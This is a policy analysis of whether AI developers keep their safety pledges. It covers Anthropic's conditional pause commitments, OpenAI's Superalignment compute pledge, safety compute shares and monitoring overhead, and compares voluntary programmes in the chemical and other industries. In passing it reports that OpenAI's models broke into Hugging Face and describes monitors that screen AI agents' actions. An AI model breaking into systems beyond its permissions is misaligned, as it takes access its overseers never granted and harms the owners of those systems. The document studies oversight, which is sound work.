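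The postponed releases resemble what the 2023 policy would have required. Under the current policy, Anthropic only "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has made no commitment to delay. A reader could have concluded from this that a delay was possible, but could not have predicted what would trigger it or how long it would last. In this case, the withdrawn 2023 policy may have been the better guide to what Anthropic did.

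In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He proposes a law that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The proposal resembles Anthropic's old promise but would apply to every company. He also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research, at least four times as long as the delay Anthropic has chosen for itself. The difference fits Kaplan's argument, because a company can accept a longer delay if its competitors face the same one.

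### Are pledges that depend on rivals more predictable?

Anthropic's policy now contains two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, a situation it thinks likely enough to prepare for.

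A company is more likely to keep a promise that never requires it to fall behind careless competitors. Suppose a company would keep an unconditional promise to pause in 10% of the cases where it applied. If the promise were conditional, the company would keep it 80% of the time, but the condition would hold in only 15% of those cases. The company would then pause in 12% of all cases, only slightly more often than before. An outsider who could see whether the condition held could still predict pauses much better, because the company would pause 80% of the time when it held and almost never otherwise. But Anthropic says that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and outsiders usually know even less.

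OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments also differ in what they require when evidence about competitors is unclear. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can continue when it is uncertain. OpenAI's provision is therefore more predictable, as long as the company doesn't change it.

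Conditional pledges commit companies to little when each one waits for the others. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. None of them said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. All three can keep their word while continuing to develop AI indefinitely, so their statements are of little use for predicting what they will do until somebody can verify what the others are doing.

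### Which commitments survived?

Anthropic's commitments to procedures and disclosure have lasted best. It still has an officer responsible for the policy and a way for employees to report violations. Anthropic replaced the reports on capabilities and safeguards that it introduced in 2024 with broader risk reports. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law, so the more detailed policy remains voluntary and easy to change.

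Anthropic also kept its commitments to safeguards it had already built. The third version promises to "maintain or improve" the protections against biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic activated in 2025. The company had already paid to develop them, and removing them would be conspicuous. But it dropped its commitment to stop if it could not build adequate safeguards for future models, and nobody could estimate in advance what those safeguards would cost. Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's weaker wording on holds and OpenAI's provision on competitors also loosened promises that could become very expensive.

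Anthropic has revised even commitments that specified precise numbers. In October 2024, along with the safety margin, it removed a provision for using 1% of compute to draw out a model's full ability during testing. It replaced the provision with a general requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make. An auditor with usage logs could have checked the 1% figure, but would have to judge what attackers would do to check the new requirement.

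## Does safety spending follow what companies say?

In July 2023, five months before it published its first framework, OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on controlling AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. The Seoul and White House texts contain no amounts, so this promise provides a rare chance to compare a stated figure with what a company later did.

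### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI gave the work to a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

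OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

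Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. If so, the pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's influence. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning, in which case OpenAI never really started to carry out the pledge.

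The pledge's wording makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. The table shows what each would require, as a share of the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total, in years of the full 2023 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
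| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% | 0.2 |

The team clearly did not get 20% in its first year. The sources' statements don't show whether it got 5%, and they are compatible with 1% or 2%. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute at the end, it has until July 2027.

The base of the 20% is also ambiguous. "Secured to date" fixes the amount at the July 2023 level, and "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI's total compute has since grown tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount is 2% of the current total, so the company could correctly describe the same chips as 20% and a critic as 2%.

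OpenAI pledged the compute to an effort that might include work outside the Superalignment team. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism by stressing rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. If OpenAI counts such testing towards the 20%, it could claim to be keeping the pledge without the team. This would stretch the original announcement, which was about controlling superintelligence.

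After only ten months, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute, so it seems unlikely that the company had planned all along to provide most of it in the fourth year. Anyone who expected from the 2023 pledge that the team would get about a fifth of the company's compute was badly wrong. OpenAI made the pledge in an announcement, not in a framework, so this case is evidence about how far to trust the company's spending promises in general.

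### Anthropic's 6%

Three years later, on 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work, but it did not promise any particular share.

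The Indian Express reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule prevents a company from inflating its safety share with work it would do anyway to improve its products. But someone still has to decide whether work serves both purposes equally or mainly serves safety, and a person who classifies generously could get a much higher safety share from the same usage logs.

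Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, The Indian Express and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, treat it as the safety share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, which would make the figure irrelevant to safety spending. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range for only one kind of safety work, reporting that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

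Most of these accounts describe 12% as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. If they are right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety took 4% of the rest, compared with 12% for AI-driven research. But 12% may instead be the share of compute that AI research agents used. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting those agents' compute, which would give it good reason to publish how much they use. The accounts agree on the 6%, so that is the safer figure to use.

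Even the 6% figure depends on which total safety spending is compared with. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If 6% of research compute spending had gone to safety that year, it would have come to about $246 million, or 3.6% of all compute spending and 2.5% of total expenses. This is only an illustration, because it applies a share from one week in 2026 to costs from 2025, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

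The illustration also leaves out salaries. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today. A team that reads transcripts and interviews colleagues, for example, might use almost no compute. A company can therefore devote a small share of its compute to safety but a larger share of its staff, and one that wanted to look good could report whichever share was higher.

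A single week may also be unrepresentative. If Anthropic had started a training run the following week that doubled its research compute, its safety share would have fallen to 3% without any change in its safety work. Conversely, the two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training that OpenAI announced in August probably raised its safety share, even if nobody did any more safety research.

### Monitoring costs at OpenAI

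OpenAI's monitoring system, described earlier, adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). It doesn't follow that OpenAI spends 20% on safety and Anthropic 6%, or that OpenAI has kept its 2023 pledge.

The monitoring system covers only the riskiest work and adds 20% to the compute that work uses. If that work uses a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring adds 2% to the company's total, and if it uses half, monitoring adds 10%. Even if the system covered everything, monitoring would be about 17% of the new total (20 units out of 120).

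The overhead also omits safety research and testing outside the monitoring system. It depends on how much risky work OpenAI does, so a company that doubled its training runs would double its monitoring compute without hiring any safety researchers. A monitor that caught the same problems with less compute would lower the percentage without reducing safety.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic counts screening its research agents as safety work. The company says it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. If its 6% includes this screening, part of that figure is a routine cost of using agents. If not, the figure omits a safeguard that OpenAI considers expensive enough to report.

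OpenAI's 20% is still useful evidence that the company will accept a substantial cost for safety, and OpenAI says it won't pass that cost on to customers. But it took this on after its models broke into Hugging Face. Readers of its framework could have expected some monitoring but couldn't have estimated how much.

### Counting papers

Outsiders who can't see a company's budget can count its publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Finke, is the most direct attempt. It uses the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (dating back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (back to 2023). Finke had a Gemini model estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then classified each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve to show how the safety share of each company's publications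 changed over time.

The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation would suggest the opposite, although the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke doubts how closely publications track what he wants to measure. He suggests that safety research may have kept its share of Anthropic's work while the teams behind products such as Claude Code became more vocal.

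One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not searched. Leaving them out lowers Anthropic's share and could explain some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety posts to that site over time. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it treats those models' risks.

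The most serious objection to using publications to measure safety work is that leading companies often publish their safety research but rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Safety's share of publications would then tend to be higher than its share of work, and could rise just because a company became more secretive about capabilities. Finke also gives each item the same weight, so a short post counts as much as a year-long project.

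Counts of research across the whole field avoid some of these problems but give little information about individual companies. Researchers at Georgetown University found that safety made up about 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Among 172,621 papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the share was 5%. These figures cover more than catastrophic risks, so a narrower definition of safety would presumably give lower shares. OpenAI did not appear in the study as a major contributor to AI research, which shows how much of a company's work such a count can miss.

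### Counting people

Published headcounts are less reliable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across many tasks) and fewer than 200 on safety. The second number would be less than 1% of the first, but the article gives no counting method. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

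These numbers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement in November that it had moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. That one reorganisation involved more than half as many people as the film's total for the whole field. Either the film's count was out of date or, more likely, it was based on a much narrower definition. An engineer who protects model weights from theft does safety work under most frameworks, but probably wouldn't appear in a count of alignment researchers.

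Anthropic's safety share can't be calculated from the 100 employees either without knowing how many technical employees the company has and how many already worked on safety. How long they stay also matters. For example, a headcount at OpenAI would have included about 25 people on the Superalignment team in early 2024 and none by the end of May.

Job postings are public and dated, so they could show whether a company is looking for more safety staff. But they don't show who the company employs. Anthropic could move 100 employees into or out of safety work without advertising a job, and another company could advertise a safety job for a year and not fill it.

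### A billion dollars each

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would supply evaluators to work inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years in "building capacity in this area", which in context means independent evaluation. In its press release, Accenture describes the same money as an investment "in AI safety" and, in the subheading, as one in "building AI safely".

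The difference in wording could change how much Anthropic has to spend by hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic can't count the salaries of its own alignment researchers if the money is for independent evaluation, but it probably can if the money is for AI safety, and it might then reach $1 billion without spending anything extra. If Anthropic used 6% of the research compute that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 on safety each year, that compute would cost $1.2 billion over five years, even if its compute budget never grew.

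Both companies also say only that they "expect" to invest the money. Accenture warns in its release that statements using words like this are not promises that it will meet its targets. The language is standard for a company with public shareholders, but it means neither company would clearly break its word by spending less.

Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's estimated expenses in 2025. If those expenses doubled, the share would fall to about 1%. Unlike a fixed percentage, a fixed sum becomes easier to afford as a company grows. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had the same weakness, because the 20% applied only to the compute the company had at the time.

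Adding the two amounts and reporting $2 billion in new safety spending would also be a mistake. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, so some of the money could be counted twice, once when Anthropic pays it and again when Accenture spends it on staff. Accenture may also have commercial reasons to invest, since it could sell evaluation services to other AI companies.

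### Do frameworks contain budgets?

METR's comparison of frameworks covers nine elements, none of which is a budget. Anthropic's first policy did include a figure of 1% of compute, but it covered only one part of testing, and the company later removed it. The frameworks indicate what kinds of safety work to expect, but give almost no basis for predicting how much a company will spend on them.

It is therefore hard to test whether spending follows the frameworks. The clearest test of a spending promise is OpenAI's 20% pledge, and the available testimony suggests that OpenAI did not keep it in the first year. The large commitments of money and compute in 2026 came in announcements separate from the frameworks, and OpenAI's monitoring came after an incident. Companies may still spend more on safety because of their frameworks, as Karnofsky believes happened with Anthropic's work on jailbreaks,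 but no published budget shows this.

Company accounts are more useful for estimating total spending than the share spent on safety. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed finances when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used those documents to divide their spending into research compute, other compute and staff, with no category for safety. Anthropic's listing in November should give outsiders better figures for its total costs.

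Outside estimates of total compute also depend on what is counted. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the computing capacity used for these sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so Anthropic's safety share of total compute would look smaller than OpenAI's even if both did the same amount of safety work and served the same number of customers this way.

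Anthropic's 6% is the best candidate for a figure that outsiders could track over time, because the company says it will publish its measurements regularly and wants embedded evaluators to monitor them. In November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised another report on the speed of AI progress inside the company and its safety practices. He did not say whether it would include a new figure for safety compute. A new figure would be comparable with the July estimate only if it used the same rule for counting work that serves both safety and capability. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method, so another company's 6% could measure something quite different.

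Publication counts already cover several years, and anyone can repeat them. But they are the easiest measure for a company to change without changing its spending, since it can publish more of its safety work or less of its other work.

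## Did voluntary promises change conduct in other industries?

Too few AI safety frameworks exist to show whether a published promise changes what a company does. Older voluntary programmes in other industries had hundreds or thousands of members, and researchers have compared those members with companies that never joined. Where a programme relied on companies' own reports, members usually did no better than non-members and sometimes did worse. Programmes with outside auditors have a better record, although studies disagree about them too.

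### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry lost much of its public support. The share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices.

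The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

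King and Lenox measured pollution with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By the end, 160 of the companies were members. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below normal for its size and sub-industry.

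Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly the typical spread among comparable facilities. When King and Lenox compared the same companies before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm.

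The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully point to large reductions under Responsible Care. But after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to the companies that had not joined. In that case, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect on the industry.

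Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than was normal for their sub-industries. This selection effect is the opposite of the one that seemed likely among AI companies. A company with a poor record has more to gain from belonging to a respectable programme.

The study has two main weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Pollution was also only one of the programme's concerns. Responsible Care may have made accidents like Bhopal less likely, but they are too rare for this kind of comparison to show it.

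### A worked example of selection

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* re-examined Responsible Care using toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their figures show that the program's estimated effect depends on the method.

A before-and-after comparison makes the programme look like a triumph. Members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000. After ten years, the share remaining would be

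0.882¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

which is a fall of about 72%.

Non-members' pollution per employee fell by 2.6% a year, or about 23% over the decade. Members' fell faster, by about 9 percentage points a year, so the programme looks better in the raw figures even with a comparison group.

But members started out much dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they join anything, because they have more cheap improvements left to make. A plant that has an accidental release one year will also seem to improve the next year if it doesn't have another.

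Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used a regression to adjust for recorded differences between plants, including size, sub-industry and past pollution. This reversed the result, and members appeared to pollute about 27% more than comparable non-members.

That figure is misleading too, because companies differ in ways that nobody records. A company that finds it hard to reduce pollution may join to look greener. To correct for this, the researchers needed what economists call an instrumental variable, something that makes a plant's owner more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant's own pollution.

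In their example, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper or more useful for the whole company. A Dow plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The researchers used several instruments of this kind for companies with more than one plant. For all companies, they used others, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

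| Method | What it seems to show |
|---|---|
| Members before and after | Pollution fell 11.8% a year |
| Members against non-members, raw figures | Members' pollution fell 9.2 points a year faster |
| Adjusted for recorded differences | Members polluted about 27% more |
| Corrected for selection as well | Members polluted 5% more (95% interval: 2% less to 12% more) |

The first two rows are yearly trends and the last two are differences in level, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The corrected estimate is not statistically different from zero, and even at the favourable end of the interval, membership reduced pollution by only 2%.

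The instrument used in this correction would be invalid if Dow developed cleaner equipment in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey would then directly affect Louisiana's pollution. The researchers ran statistical tests and found no sign of a problem, but such tests can't prove that an instrument is valid.

The study also addresses criticism of the earlier one by King and Lenox. They compared each company with itself over time, but few companies joined or left Responsible Care during the 1990s, so this comparison drew on few cases. They also relied partly on production figures that factories reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

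The effect varied around this average. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership significantly reduced pollution in about 1% of the yearly observations of members' plants and significantly increased it in roughly a third. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to benefit, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. Cleaner plants may have treated membership as a substitute for further work on pollution.

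### A numerical target for toxic releases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was much more precise in its 33/50 programme. It asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Anyone could follow the totals in the Toxics Release Inventory.

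Sam, Innes and Khanna note in *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?* that the promises were still unenforceable by design. In a passage quoted by Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would not get extra scrutiny for staying out or leniency for joining. Companies may have hoped for more than neutral treatment, since Khanna and Damon (1999) found in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* that public recognition, lower liability and lower costs under mandatory rules were strong incentives to join.

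The programme began in 1991 but counted reductions from 1988, so a company could meet part of the target with cuts it had made before the programme started. A drop between 1988 and 1995 is therefore weak evidence of what the programme achieved.

Khanna and Damon compared chemical companies that joined a regulator's voluntary program with companies that did not, and corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They found that joining led to a significant decline in releases of the targeted chemicals. For several years, this was the main evidence that an unenforceable promise to a regulator could change what companies did.

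The most important objection is that an analyst may credit the voluntary programme with the effect of a legal ban. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out by law. Changes in what factories had to report can also create false reductions. A research summary published by the US National Science Foundation describes the need to separate the ban and the reporting changes from the effect of joining the programme.

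Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found a much less favourable result. According to the summary in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's later paper, participants in the chemical and metal industries increased their pollution relative to similar companies outside the programme.

*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participating facilities reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participating ones. The effect was weaker when the analysis recorded participation by company instead of by facility. This may be because a company could take part with only some of its facilities, so the company-level analysis would count some non-participating facilities as participants.

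The studies used different chemicals, weights and units of comparison, so their results can't simply be tallied as two in favour and one against. The programme may well have sped up reductions at the facilities that took part. It is much less clear that it made the air around them less toxic, because a factory can release fewer pounds of chemicals overall without releasing less of the most dangerous ones.

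### Certified environmental management

ISO 14001 is a standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. A facility that adopts it must review its practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. The standard does not set pollution limits or require a facility to prove that it complies with the law.

Unlike early Responsible Care, ISO 14001 usually involves an outside check. A facility can declare that it meets the standard, but the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages a third-party audit. Certified facilities then undergo annual audits. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, according to Potoski and Prakash (2005) in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*.

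Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. After correcting for selection, they estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months out of 24. The average facility in the sample was listed for 2.7 months. The 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from about a week to three and a half months.

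The correction depends on a questionable assumption. Potoski and Prakash used a facility's emissions to explain why it joined, and assumed that emissions had no other effect on whether it later broke the rules. They argue that air pollution law mostly prescribes equipment and procedures rather than limiting how much a facility emits. But a facility that emits more may also have more equipment that can fail and more permits to breach. The result holds without this assumption, but it then depends on the statistical form of the model, which is hard to check.

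The finding is also limited to compliance with rules that the state already enforced, which certification seems to have improved. Some companies may have been breaking those rules out of ignorance, and a management system is well suited to fixing that. Getting companies to do things that no law requires would be a harder test of certification.

The evidence is divided on whether certification improves environmental performance. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) cites one study that found lower emissions after certification, another that found no clear effect on environmental performance, and research on British sites where certification did not improve compliance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention a study of Quebec paper mills in which certified mills increased their pollution relative to others. An outside audit evidently doesn't guarantee a better result, perhaps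 because these audits examine the management system and not the pollution.

### Broad statements of principle

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive send a letter of support. It must then report on its progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. For most of the 2000s, a company could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it.

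The Compact's designers deliberately left out enforcement. They thought companies would improve by learning from each other, and they kept the entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could join. The Compact is therefore a fair test of whether shared norms can work without enforcement.

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 American companies, 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010. They used analysts' ratings, which listed "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. A recycling programme or a human rights policy could count as a strength whether or not it worked. Concerns covered more serious matters, such as hazardous waste, large emissions and labour abuses. The distinction matters because other researchers had found that recorded environmental concerns were related to actual pollution, while recorded environmental strengths were not.

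Members had more strengths and more concerns than non-members. In a simple comparison, their concerns score was 1.45 standard deviations higher. But companies with more concerns were also more likely to join, so Berliner and Prakash used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much members changed after joining with how much other companies changed over the same years. This roughly halved the gap in concerns, to 0.71 standard deviations. Members' strengths also rose, by 1.45 standard deviations.

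Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took inexpensive, visible steps while their serious problems got worse relative to other companies', which is close to decoupling. But joining a United Nations programme may also attract critics, in which case analysts would find more problems even at a company whose conduct had not changed. When the researchers tried to adjust for scrutiny, members still had more concerns, but that model could not control for every fixed difference between companies. With only 42 members, a few scandals could also have a large effect on the results.

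The selection problem is worse for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement committing their companies to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the companies that signed had more violations of environmental and labour law, and spent more on lobbying, than others in the same industries.

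Much of that record dates from before the statement, so it shows more about which companies signed than about how signing affected their conduct. Large companies also have more sites for regulators to inspect. Still, anyone who took a signature as a sign that a company treated its workers better would have been misled.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

A target with a deadline should be easier to judge than a principle. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had set targets for reducing their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without announcing a result.

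The success rate depends on how one counts the targets that companies stopped mentioning. Without them, companies met 633 of 721 targets, or 88%. The rate would be 61% if companies missed all the dropped targets and 92% if they met them all. The true rate is probably nearer 61%, because a company is more likely to stop mentioning a target it is going to miss.

This study has no comparison group because it measures whether companies met their targets, not whether the targets caused the reductions. Some companies would have reached easy targets anyway, and the pandemic also lowered emissions in 2020.

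Companies that missed their targets faced only slight consequences. The press covered just three of them, and the researchers found no significant reaction from investors. But announcing the targets had improved both media coverage and environmental ratings. In terms of the model given earlier, these companies benefited from making a promise and lost almost nothing when they broke it.

### Outside checks, penalties and the threat of regulation

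The programmes differ in three features that might explain their results.

| Programme | Outside checks | Penalties | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | None required | Expulsion possible but never used | Public pressure after Bhopal | No better than non-members |
| 33/50 | Public register of releases | None | Run by the regulator | Disputed |
| ISO 14001 | Usually audits, repeated yearly | No clear sanctions | Law already covered the outcome | Better legal compliance, mixed evidence on pollution |
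| Global Compact | None | Removal for failing to report | Weak | More serious concerns than non-members |
| Business Roundtable statement | None | None | Weak | More violations than industry peers |
| 2020 emissions targets | Varied | Almost none in practice | Varied by country | 61% known to have met them |

The evidence is strongest for outside checks, mainly because Responsible Care introduced them later. Berliner and Prakash report a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), which found that members began to pollute less than non-members once third parties started monitoring them. This comes closest to isolating a single feature, because the industry and the programme stayed the same.

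But the trade association had also replaced the old codes with a new management system, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Some of the improvement may therefore be due to better rules rather than the checks. Researchers also disagree about whether the checks began in 2002 (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) or 2005 (Berliner and Prakash). Comparing ISO 14001 with early Responsible Care is even less informative, because one study measured violations of the law and the other measured pollution.

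The evidence on penalties is weaker, because none of these programmes changed its penalties while keeping everything else the same. Responsible Care had a rule on expulsion and ISO 14001 had no clear way to punish members, yet the evaluation of ISO 14001 was more favourable. This suggests that unused penalties have little effect, not that penalties in general don't matter. Trade associations may also struggle to impose penalties, because competition law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

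King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants. Twice, the institute gave its assessment to the government's nuclear regulator, which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the industry had inspections, a regulator that could punish bad performers, few companies and little price competition all at once, so this case can't show which of them reduced the risk.

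The effect of threatened regulation is the hardest to isolate. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations mostly adopt environmental codes in industries that the public and the government already distrust. Most such codes therefore begin under some kind of threat, so there are few unthreatened programmes to compare them with.

Some evidence suggests that regulators' attention matters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), an EPA paper on an initiative in Ohio, found that participants reduced emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants did. These companies may have been responding to the law, to the prospect of stricter rules or to the initiative. Joining a voluntary programme can also weaken the pressure to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may inspect members less often, which could help explain why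 some members polluted more.

Comparing members with non-members can also miss the effect of a threat of regulation. If a government says it will regulate the whole industry unless emissions fall, companies outside the programme have a reason to cut emissions too. Both groups might then improve by the same amount, and the comparison would show no effect even though the threat had worked.

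## When have disclosure rules and outside audits worked in other industries?

Most of the voluntary programmes were hard to judge because companies chose whether to join. A legal duty to publish information or submit to an audit covers careful and careless companies alike. Its effect then depends on whether the information is true and whether anyone acts on it. The best evidence on both comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment there, the pollution regulator let economists change how auditors were hired and paid at about half of the participating factories.

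### How Gujarat's auditors were normally hired

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year for about a day, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator.

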